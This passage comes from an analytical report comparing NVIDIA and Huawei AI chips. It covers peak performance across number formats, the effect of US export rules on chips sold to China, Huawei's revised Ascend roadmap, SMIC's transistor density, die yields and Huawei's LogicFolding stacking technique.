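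| Huawei 910B to 910C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Huawei 910C to 950 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.66 |

NVIDIA gained a factor of three from the shorter FP4 format, rather than the usual two, because it strengthened the FP4 circuits when it moved from the B200 to the B300. Google's TPU v6e ran FP8 no faster than BF16, so the TPU7x gained a factor of two by adding faster FP8. The TPU7x also has two of Google's large compute cores, on two chiplets, while the v6e has only one core.

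The 910C's peak is exactly twice the 910B's because it has two compute dies, each with the same peak as a 910B. The Ascend 950's headline gain comes entirely from its support for FP4.

Adding a die is still an engineering achievement. NVIDIA sold boards with two GPU dies in the 2010s, but a slow switch connected them. The link between Blackwell's two dies is fast enough for them to work as a single GPU. The B200 also does about 60 percent more FP16 arithmetic per watt than the H100, by Blablová and Rahman's figures. But a second large die costs money to manufacture, so counting it as progress overstates how much more computing a company gets from each piece of silicon.

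Growth in FP16 performance per die has slowed, from 51 percent a year between the V100 (2017) and the H100 (2022) to 4–8 percent a year between the H100 and the B300. This is partly because NVIDIA used TSMC's 4-nanometer process for both the H100 and B300 generations, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes, so the slowdown need not be permanent.

NVIDIA and Huawei both added a second die, so it has little effect on the comparison with China. An H100 die had 2.6 times the FP16 peak of a 910B die, and a B300 die has 3.0 to 3.3 times that of a 910C die, so the American lead per die grew modestly. Comparing peaks in different number formats, however, exaggerates the lead. The B300's FP4 peak is 18 times the 910C's FP16 peak, mostly because FP4 uses 4-bit numbers and FP16 uses 16-bit ones.

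### Huang's law

The same mixing of formats produces the best-known claim about GPU progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined the version of Huang's law that NVIDIA presented in 2024, which reports a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. It starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOPS in FP16, and ends with the B200, at 20,000 in FP4 with sparsity. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

- Tensor Cores and other changes from the P100 to the V100: 6.6 times
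- Further improvement in each die at FP16: 10 times
- A second die: 2 times
- The move from FP16 to FP4: 4 times
- Sparsity: 2 times

The last two items account for a factor of eight. Without them, the gain is about 130 times, which is still impressive.

Huang's law implies growth of 138 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 73 percent, even when they gave NVIDIA credit for sparsity. They object mainly to using the higher rate for prediction, because designers have already gone from 16 bits to four and can't keep halving the number of bits for long. A forecast that extends the American line at 138 percent a year would exaggerate the future gap with China.

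On the other hand, ignoring FP4 would be a mistake if developers can use it. In December 2025 IFP thought that most AI training did not yet use FP4. It also pointed out that older chips get part of the benefit when running models, because they can store a model's parameters in FP4 and do the arithmetic in FP8. Chip designers expect FP4 to be used more widely. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) describe the TPU 8t, a Google chip for training large models that does 12.6 petaFLOPS in FP4. They write that FP4 doubles the throughput of its matrix units, which implies about 6.3 petaFLOPS in FP8. The chip's headline figure is 2.7 times the TPU7x's, but in FP8 it is only about 1.4 times as fast.

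Amazon's promised tenfold increase with Trainium4 is probably also smaller in FP8. According to Goldstuck, the promise refers to FP4, which Trainium3 runs no faster than FP8. If Trainium4 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, as many chips do, it will run FP8 about five times as fast as Trainium3.

### The chips NVIDIA made for China

So far we have compared chips designed in each country, but a Chinese AI company cares more about which chips it can buy. For several years these included versions of NVIDIA's flagships adapted to American export rules. The table lists those versions, the H200 (which NVIDIA did not design specially for China), and the 910C. The last column divides the B300's TPP of 54,000 by each chip's TPP.

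| Chip | FP16 teraFLOPS | TPP | Main change from the full version | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 5,000 | slower links between chips | 10.8 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | slower links, less 64-bit arithmetic | 3.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | about 85% less AI arithmetic | 22.8 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | none | 3.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,000 | (Chinese design) | 4.5 |

The October 2022 controls restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA could therefore comply by reducing bandwidth without reducing computing performance. The A800 and H800 had essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100, but with bandwidth below the limit. Slower connections hinder training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but developers can partly work around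 them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganized its computations to reduce the effect of the slower connections.

The US government closed this route in 2023 by dropping the bandwidth condition. NVIDIA then had to cut arithmetic performance itself, and it made the H20, whose TPP is just below 2,400, another threshold in the revised rules. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* considers the H20 nearly useless, but the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all placed large orders. The US began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, and NVIDIA said in July that it would receive licenses. Chinese regulators then banned purchases, apparently to promote domestic chips.

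In 2025 the Trump administration also considered a Blackwell chip for China, the B30A. It would reportedly have had one of the B300's two dies, half the performance and about half the price. IFP estimated that a cluster of B30As for training would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Die count therefore matters for policy as well as for trend lines, because a limit on the performance of each package does little to stop a buyer who can afford twice as many packages. The administration decided against the B30A in November 2025 and approved the H200 a month later.

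The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, but it uses a newer type of HBM and has six stacks instead of five. IFP calculates that the H200 has 32 percent more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth, for a total of about 4.8 terabytes per second. It offers about 70 percent of the B300's FP8 performance per dollar, so for FP8 training, the gap between the two is much smaller in cost than in performance per chip.

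### The best chip China can buy

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the H200 decision shrank the export gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They calculate these figures by dividing the B300's TPP by the H20's and the H200's, respectively, using a slightly higher figure of 14,000 teraFLOPS for the B300 in FP4. Measured per dollar, the gap falls from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. They also find a chip-level gap of 3.54 times for the 2022 rules, because the H800 and the H200 have the same peak performance in the formats used for AI.

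These ratios depend on the B300's unusually high FP4 performance. In FP8, the server version of the B300 has about 15 times the peak performance of the H20 and 2.3 times that of the H200.

More importantly, the calculation covers only NVIDIA's chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues explicitly assume that no company sells a comparable product that is not subject to American controls, but Huawei was already selling the 910C, which has about five times the H20's TPP. If the 910C counts as the best chip a Chinese company could buy before the H200, the policy change narrowed the gap only from a factor of 4.5 to 3.4. The H200 could make a much bigger difference to the number of good chips available in China, because Huawei's output is limited.

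The trend also changes if we track the best chip that Chinese companies could buy. In 2023, before the rules tightened, they could buy an H800 with the same FP16 peak as an H100, so there was hardly any gap. Once the H800 was off the market, the best legal option was the 910B, at 376 teraFLOPS, and then the 910C, at 752. The H200 brought the figure back to 989 in 2026, no higher than three years earlier. Over the same period, the best American chip went from 989 teraFLOPS to at least 2,500, or 4,000 if Rubin is counted.

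The ratio between the best American and best Chinese designs changed much less from 2022 to 2025, rising from 2.6 to 3.3. Export policy was the main reason a gap opened between the best American chips and those Chinese companies could buy. Because the TPP limit for case-by-case review is fixed, each faster American chip will widen that gap unless the US government raises the limit or a Chinese designer overtakes the H200.

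## What the published roadmaps of NVIDIA and Huawei imply

Huawei plans to narrowly overtake NVIDIA's H200 in the first quarter of 2027, according to its roadmap, a public schedule of future chips and their specifications. Analysts compare this roadmap with NVIDIA's to project the performance ratio a few years ahead. McGuire in December 2025 and Epoch AI in September 2026 both projected that NVIDIA's lead would grow to about 17 times by 2027, but they used Huawei's original roadmap, which the company has since revised. Under the revised roadmap, the lead reaches 17.5 times at the end of 2026, then falls to about four times in FP4 and nine times in FP8 before the end of 2027.

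### Huawei's original roadmap

In September 2025, Xu announced four chips and promised a new generation every year with twice the computing performance of the last. Peak performance is in petaFLOPS and memory bandwidth in terabytes per second.

| Chip | Planned release | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
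| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | twice the 950's |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | at least 1.5 times the 960's |

Xu described the 970's figures as provisional. Huawei (2026) was still showing the same dates on a slide in April 2026.

Xu said that mainland China would trail in process nodes for a relatively long time. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting very large numbers of chips into systems it calls SuperPoDs, and Xu compared these systems, rather than single chips, with NVIDIA's. One of the roadmap's "dazzling promises", according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, is a cluster of almost a million chips in 2027, with a zettaFLOPS (a million petaFLOPS) of computing power.

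### The revision of September 2026

Huawei moved up the release of the 960 at its annual conference on September 17, 2026. *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), Huawei's own account of the keynote, lists two versions of the chip, as with the 950. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier. The 970 should follow in 2028 and a new chip, the 980, in 2029.

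The announcement doesn't give petaFLOPS figures for individual chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* lists them. The last column adds the total processing performance (TPP), calculated from the FP4 figures.

| Chip | Planned release | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 32,000 |
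| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 | 56,000 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 | 112,000 |

A second Huawei announcement supports the figures for the 960DT. Huawei (2026) rates its new 4,096-chip Atlas 960E SuperPoD at 8,000 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 16,000 in FP4, or about 2 and 4 petaFLOPS per chip.

Most of the improvement is in FP4. The 960PR has twice the FP4 performance that Huawei promised for the 960 a year earlier, and the 970's FP4 target has risen by 75 percent, from 8 petaFLOPS to 14. The 960's FP8 performance is unchanged, though the chip is due earlier, and the 970's FP8 target has fallen from 4 petaFLOPS to 3.6. Tom's Hardware infers that Huawei substantially reworked its low-precision circuits. NVIDIA did something similar with the B300, so Huawei is now using a method that had widened the American lead.

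The 960PR's 8 petaFLOPS will be hard to use except for reading prompts. To reach that peak, the chip must do about 3,300 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 420 for the 960DT. The 960DT should be faster at writing answers, despite having half the FP4 peak.

### NVIDIA's next three generations

NVIDIA's plans extend to 2028, but they become vague after the first new generation.

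| Chip | Expected | FP4 petaFLOPS | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | on sale since 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Rubin | late 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Rubin Ultra | largest racks in 2028 | 38 (estimate) | 31 (estimate) |
| Feynman | 2028 | no figure | no figure |

Tom's Hardware lists Rubin's FP4 performance as 35 petaFLOPS for training and 50 for inference, which means running a finished model. Epoch AI uses 35. Using 50 instead raises every ratio of Rubin's FP4 performance to another chip's by more than 40 percent, so it helps to check which figure an analyst has used.

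The estimates for Rubin Ultra come from Epoch AI, which thinks the chip could have one to two times Rubin's FP4 performance. Its central estimate of 38 petaFLOPS assumes that the chip has as much logic as Rubin and runs at a slightly higher clock speed. Epoch AI thinks memory bandwidth could be between 22 and 41 terabytes per second.

Feynman should bring a larger change. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to build it with two stacked layers of logic made on a 1.6-nanometer-class process, which would fit more than twice as many transistors per square millimeter as Rubin. Huawei has a similar technique called LogicFolding, but doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

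### Where "17 times" comes from

McGuire and Epoch AI seem to agree closely, but they probably reached their figures by different routes.

McGuire compared the two companies' best chips by TPP. He found NVIDIA about five times ahead in 2025 and projected a 17-fold lead by the second half of 2027. The projection fits a comparison between Rubin, at 50 petaFLOPS, and Huawei's older 910C:

(50,000 × 4) ÷ 12,000 = 16.7

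McGuire's charts show the best chip on sale in the first half of each year, so a chip released in a fourth quarter first counts in the following year. The 910C would still represent Huawei because the 950 has a lower TPP and the 960 was not due until the end of 2027. With the lower figure of 35 petaFLOPS for Rubin, the same comparison gives 11.7.

Epoch AI put the B300's peak FP4 performance at 6.75 times the 950's and projected a gap of roughly 17.5 times "by next year", meaning 2027. It does not name the chips behind the second figure, but Rubin and the 950 give that ratio (35 ÷ 2 petaFLOPS). A Rubin Ultra with twice Rubin's performance and the original 960 would give the same ratio (70 ÷ 4). The first pair is more likely, since Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra is only 38 petaFLOPS.

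Huawei's system comparison also implies a gap of this size. Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, would have 6.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's NVL144, a rack of 72 Rubin chips (the "144" is the number of dies). Huawei would therefore use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, which means each Rubin would be about 17 times as powerful as each 950DT.

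McGuire and Epoch AI therefore agree partly by coincidence, because McGuire used the higher Rubin figure and a stronger Huawei chip. The ratio of 17.5 is a sound comparison of Rubin and the 950 in FP4, but FP4 is the format in which Rubin is strongest. In FP16, Rubin's peak performance is only 5.3 times that of the 910C.

### The ratio under the revised roadmap

Amazon began offering servers with Rubin in December 2026, so the 17.5-fold gap opened slightly earlier than Epoch AI projected. The next table projects the gap forward, assuming that both companies release their chips on schedule, that Rubin is half as fast in FP8 as in FP4, and that Rubin Ultra matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

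| Date | NVIDIA chip | FP4 ratio, original roadmap | FP4 ratio, revised roadmap | FP8 ratio, revised roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | B300 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| December 2026 | Rubin | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| End of March 2027 | Rubin | 17.5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| End of September 2027 | Rubin | 17.5 | 4.4 | 8.75 |
| End of 2027 | Rubin | 8.75 | 4.4 | 8.75 |
| End of 2028, without Feynman | Rubin Ultra | 4.75 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

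Even under the original roadmap, the gap would have halved when the 960 came out. Under the revised one, it halves three quarters earlier, and the FP4 gap then halves again. If NVIDIA instead released a Rubin Ultra with twice Rubin's performance in late 2027, the FP4 ratio would return to 8.75 and the FP8 ratio to 17.5.

Rubin's lead shrinks more smoothly when measured by TPP, because the 910C can count as Huawei's best chip until the 960DT becomes the first to beat it. Rubin has 11.7 times the TPP of Huawei's best chip in December 2026, 8.75 times after the 960DT arrives and 4.4 times after the 960PR. McGuire expected Huawei to need until the end of 2027 to beat the H200. The 960DT is now due to do so in early 2027, but only by 16,000 to 15,800.

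Feynman could reverse the trend in 2028, but restoring the 17.5-fold FP4 lead of December 2026 would take an unusually large jump. To lead the 970 by that much, Feynman would need 245 petaFLOPS, seven times as many as Rubin. If performance rose only in line with Epoch AI's figures for transistor density, Feynman would reach about 78 petaFLOPS, or 5.6 times the 970. Its performance could well be higher, because NVIDIA also plans larger packages.

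The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT and would have 2.3 times that of the 960DT. Rubin Ultra would have 2.2 times the bandwidth of the 970, by the central estimate. The last two ratios are close to the 2.5 of 2024, so under its roadmap Huawei would roughly keep pace with NVIDIA without closing the gap.

The projections use Huawei to represent China. McGuire gives one figure for a domestic rival. It puts Cambricon's best chip at the end of 2025, the Siyuan 590, at 80 percent of an A100's performance, which implies a TPP of about 4,000. Cambricon would need a chip four times as powerful to match Huawei's 960DT.

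### How the ratio can grow while the lag stays the same

Epoch AI reports both a growing ratio and a steady lag of three to four years. These findings are compatible. If American performance multiplies by a factor g each year and a Chinese company reaches each level L years later, the performance ratio is:

R = g^L

With a lag of four years, the ratio of American to Chinese performance is about 5 if American performance grows by 50 percent a year and 16 if it doubles every year. Faster American growth therefore raises the ratio even if the lag does not grow.

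NVIDIA's history shows how large the effect can be. The table below covers a hypothetical follower that releases an exact copy of each leading NVIDIA chip four years after the original.

| Year | NVIDIA's chip (TPP) | Follower's chip (TPP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A100 (5,000) | V100 (2,000) | 2.5 |
| 2024 | B200 (36,000) | A100 (5,000) | 7.2 |
| 2026 | Rubin (140,000) | H100 (15,800) | 8.9 |

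The lag is four years in every row, but the ratio more than triples. The ratio also jumps whenever the leader releases a chip. Before Rubin came out, the leader's B300 had 3.4 times the peak performance of the follower's H100, and Rubin's launch raised the ratio to 8.9. Some of the increase from 6.75 to 17.5 in Epoch AI's comparison has the same cause, since Rubin arrived between two Huawei generations.

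The ratio is the relevant measure of how many Chinese chips it takes to replace one American chip. The lag in years is better for judging when Chinese developers will have hardware as good as what American developers use today.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of the lag on two comparisons, which both suggest about four years. The Ascend 950 has about half the FP8 performance of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. In Huawei's earlier roadmap, the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, from late 2024, was the 970, planned for late 2028. The revised roadmap would shorten the second lag to less than three years, because the 960PR should reach 8 petaFLOPS in FP4 by the third quarter of 2027, compared with 9 for the B200.

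Requiring Huawei to match a chip fully, and not just approach it, gives these lags:

| NVIDIA chip | Level to match | First Huawei chip to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | 2 petaFLOPS in FP8 | 960DT, early 2027 | 4–5 years |
| B200, late 2024 | 4.5 petaFLOPS in FP8 | 980, 2029 | 4–5 years |
| B200, late 2024 | 9 petaFLOPS in FP4 | 970, 2028 | 3–4 years |
| B300, 2025 | 13.5 petaFLOPS in FP4 | 970, 2028 | about 3 years |
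| Rubin, late 2026 | 35 petaFLOPS in FP4 | none by the end of 2029 | over 3 years |
| B200, late 2024 | 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth | 960DT, early 2027 | just over 2 years |

Epoch AI's range of three to four years therefore still looks about right for FP4, but it somewhat understates Huawei's lag in FP8 and overstates it in memory bandwidth. Companies also implement 4-bit numbers differently, so equal FP4 peaks may not be equally useful to a developer. NVIDIA quotes its peaks in a format called NVFP4, while Huawei is adding its own HiF4, which Xu described as more precise than other 4-bit formats.

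### How well the companies have kept to their plans

All of these projections assume that the companies deliver what they announced, and neither has a perfect record.

Huawei launched a card with the 950PR in March 2026, within the promised quarter, but its FP4 peak was 1.56 petaFLOPS, 22 percent below the 2 petaFLOPS on the roadmap. A similar shortfall in the 960PR would leave Rubin 5.6 times ahead in late 2027, instead of 4.4. The card may fall short because it runs the chip at lower power than a large server does. In July 2026 Huawei exhibited an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 1,024 accelerator cards. 董's *华为全联接大会*, an article on the September conference, gives its rated performance as 2,000 petaFLOPS in FP4, or almost 2 per card. However, Huawei may have calculated this by multiplying the design figure by the number of cards.

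The exhibited system was also an eighth of the planned size, which Huawei had said would be up to 8,192 chips by the fourth quarter of 2026. The company now says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware could not find the full configuration on Huawei's website and is unsure which version customers are buying. Huawei reports good test results for the 950DT and expects Chinese developers to start training models on it in 2027.

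An early 960DT may also take a while to reach large data centers. According to 董, the air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions of the 960 SuperPoD go on sale only in the third and fourth quarters of 2027. A buyer waiting for a complete system would therefore get it at most one quarter earlier than originally planned, even though the chip itself is three quarters early.

NVIDIA has had delays of its own. In 2025 it planned a 2027 launch for the NVL576, a system that connects 576 Rubin Ultra dies or packages, depending on how NVIDIA counts them. Epoch AI cites reports that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed until 2028. According to early reports, the chip would have a terabyte of memory, but NVIDIA is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce and expensive. Rubin Ultra's delay also casts some doubt on Feynman's 2028 launch date, since NVIDIA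 would have to launch two generations close together.

Huawei's plan nevertheless seems harder to carry out than NVIDIA's. The TPP of Huawei's best chip would have to grow by 56 percent a year to get from the 910C to the 980 by 2029, or by 37 percent a year if we count only the 980's FP8 performance. It grew by 24 percent a year from 2019 to 2024. Better transistors would contribute little to this growth. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same manufacturing process as the 950, and the 970's process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Huawei would have to get most of the remaining gain by redesigning its circuits and fitting more silicon into each package.

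## Manufacturing evidence on how far Chinese chips can improve

Huawei can keep to its roadmap only if Chinese factories can make the chips. The best evidence of whether they can comes from teardowns, in which laboratories cut open finished chips and measure their circuits. China's most advanced process fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the one NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Teardowns also show that many of Huawei's most powerful chips contain dies from Taiwan.

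### Three gains that multiply

Epoch AI lists three standard ways to raise a chip's performance: packing transistors more densely, making each die larger, and putting more dies in a package. The gains multiply:

peak performance = transistor density × area per die × dies per package × performance per transistor

The last factor covers everything else, such as circuit design, clock speed and power. The table uses this formula to split NVIDIA's lead over the Ascend 950DT. Lockwood's online notes on AI hardware list the 950DT at 547 teraFLOPS in FP16. Rubin's two compute dies are assumed to be about as large as the B300's.

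| Comparison | FP16 ratio | From density | From total logic area | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and 950DT | 4.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Rubin and 950DT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Transistor density and chip area explain a factor of 2.4 of the B300's lead over Huawei and a factor of four of Rubin's. The factor is larger for Rubin almost entirely because TSMC makes it on a denser process. Huawei could in principle close the rest of the gap through better design, although a better process also lets a chip run faster on the same power.

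### Transistor density

Lithography machines print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export bans keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 193 nanometers. It makes up for the longer wavelength by patterning the same layer several times, apparently up to four, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

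SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) measured N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's older N6. The next table compares the two foundries' processes.

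| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Timing | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | in production | Ascend 950 and 960 |
| SMIC N+4 | about 138 (estimate) | by 2028 | probably Ascend 970 |
| SMIC N+5 | about 164 (estimate) | around 2030 | unknown |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | in production | Rubin |
| TSMC A16 | over 250 (estimate) | by 2028 | Feynman |

Ahmad and Wagner base their N+4 and N+5 estimates on the size of a standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. Density rises as the cell's height and the spacing between its transistor gates shrink. In N+3 these are 228 and 57 nanometers. If SMIC could reduce them to 198 and 54, density would rise by:

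(228 × 57) ÷ (198 × 54) = 1.22

SMIC has not announced these dimensions, and reaching them would be hard. More layers would need quadruple patterning, which adds manufacturing steps and leaves less room for alignment errors. N+5 would probably also require moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports an industry consensus that mass production at 5 nanometers and below requires EUV. N+4 would test that belief, because its estimated density matches that of TSMC's 5-nanometer process. But a good process provides power efficiency as well as density. Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design, but a less efficient process still handicaps AI chips, because heat limits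 how fast their circuits can run.

China is trying to build its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI thinks these efforts probably won't succeed until after 2030. Meanwhile, Chinese companies can still buy many DUV machines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that ASML can still ship a DUV model that can make 7-nanometer chips, even to some SMIC facilities. They add that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American equipment controls months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

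Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022. It has created a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. SMIC is licensing its N+3 process to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. These steps should help China make more chips at today's density, but they do much less to increase density.

### What teardowns found in the 910B and 910C

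In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found that TSMC had made its Ascend 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Korean suppliers Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

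According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analyzed in 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped producing it. Huawei had obtained nearly three million of these dies through Sophgo, a Chinese company that ordered them from TSMC as if they were its own. That is more dies than were in all the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025, according to estimates by Patel and colleagues.

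SMIC also made Ascend dies, and Lockwood says the 910C's dies came from SMIC. This doesn't necessarily contradict the teardowns, which covered only some samples. But it means that the performance figures on a 910C's data sheet don't show which country's factory made the dies.

The 910C's 752 teraFLOPS are therefore good evidence of Huawei's design skill but weak evidence of progress in Chinese factories. The same problem affects the whole Chinese trend from 2019 to 2024, because TSMC made the original Ascend 910 and at least some of the dies for both successors. The growth of about 24 percent a year over that period can't be treated as the growth rate of a domestic industry.

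The Ascend 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC. Its total processing performance (TPP) is lower than the 910C's, partly because Huawei chose smaller dies, which makes sense when yields are low.

### Yield and the smaller dies of the Ascend 950

A single defect can ruin a die, so yield falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the share of dies without any is:

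yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters. It assumes that 70 percent of the chip's dies work, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. The table applies the same defect density to larger dies. The last column gives the chance that two dies both work if the manufacturer joins them without testing them first.

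| Die | Area in mm² | Working dies | Working two-die stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 12% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | 3% |
| Die near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 1–2% |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 1 percent. This figure matters mainly for vertical stacking, because a manufacturer can test dies before placing them side by side in a package.

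On the table's assumptions, moving to smaller dies would give Huawei twice as much working silicon per wafer. The 950 also has slightly more TPP per square millimeter, so a wafer of 950 dies would provide about 2.2 times as much total computing performance as a wafer of 910C dies. Huawei gave up peak performance per chip but probably gained a lot of computing power per wafer.

It is uncertain how close the 70 percent assumption is to SMIC's real yield. Blablová and Rahman cite 2025 reports that SMIC's 7-nanometer process yields less than 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC's. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields poor but expect them to improve as the process matures. Yield also depends on die size. If SMIC got 50 percent on a die as large as the 910C's, the formula would give 66 percent for the 950's. A yield between a third and two-thirds therefore seems plausible for the 950,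 though the true figure may have changed since those reports.

The formula also underestimates the share of AI chips that can be sold. These chips contain many identical cores, so a company can switch off the faulty ones and sell the rest of the die. Lockwood lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 active matrix cores. The 950PR card that Huawei launched in March 2026 has 28. The lower core count accounts for the card's entire 22 percent shortfall from the roadmap's FP4 figure (28 ÷ 36 = 0.78), so lower power is probably not the cause. Imperfect manufacturing can therefore reduce a chip's peak performance as well as the number of chips. A manufacturer may also disable working cores to create a cheaper product, so the yield can't be inferred from the number of active cores.

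### More silicon in each package

Huawei's revised roadmap lists the Ascend 970 at 3.6 times the FP8 performance of the 950, but N+4 would account for only about a 1.2-fold increase. If the remaining threefold increase came entirely from more silicon, the 970 would need about 2,400 square millimeters of logic, or six dies the size of the 950's.

That is technically possible. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have room for 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die, including the space for memory. China also has strong packaging companies, such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But each additional die or memory stack can fail, and a faulty package wastes the good parts inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's earlier Ascend packages worked. Maintaining that rate with three times as much logic would be difficult.

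NVIDIA can also use larger packages. TSMC plans to raise its package size limit to 9.5 times the maximum die area in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Larger packages may let Huawei meet its targets, but they are unlikely to give it an advantage over NVIDIA.

### How LogicFolding works

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The company launched its first chip of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. The process has four main steps:

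1. Designers split a circuit block between two layers, placing parts that exchange data directly above one another.
2. The foundry makes each layer on a separate wafer, using its existing DUV process.
3. A machine aligns the wafers face to face and joins their copper pads directly, which engineers call hybrid bonding. The pads are 1.5 micrometers apart, and TrendForce (2026) puts the number of vertical connections at about 50 million.
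4. Metal-filled holes through the lower layer connect both layers to the rest of the phone.

The main benefit is shorter wires. A signal that would have crossed a long stretch of the die can instead take a short vertical path. This saves energy and can raise the clock speed, because a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path. Tingbo He, who leads Huawei's semiconductor business, reports in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) that folding one representative core shortened its wires by about 30 percent.

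Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes what a laboratory found inside the chip. The upper layer appears to use SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one its older N+2. In the fastest processor core, most of the circuits that do calculations are in the upper layer, with cache memory underneath. Holes for power and signals take up about 8 percent of the lower layer's usable area.

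Huawei says that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter, a gain of about 54 percent. It also reports 41 percent lower power for the fastest core and a 13 percent higher maximum clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the core can't achieve both at once. Huawei measured the power saving at 0.9 volts and 2.5 gigahertz, against 1.1 volts and 2.75 gigahertz for the previous chip. The power that circuits use for switching is roughly proportional to voltage squared times clock speed:

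(0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) = 0.61

Lower voltage and clock speed thus account for 39 percentage points of the 41 percent saving. The saving is still real if, as Huawei says, the new core performs equally well at those lower settings.

### Two ways to count transistors

The starting figure of 155 million seems to conflict with the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured for the same Kirin 9030. The difference comes from the method. Huawei divides two transistors by the area of the smallest repeating unit in a cell. With Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions, that gives:

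2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) = 154 million per mm²

Ahmad and Wagner instead use a weighted average of two common circuits, which is closer to how foundries are usually compared. By that measure, Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million becomes about 295 million.

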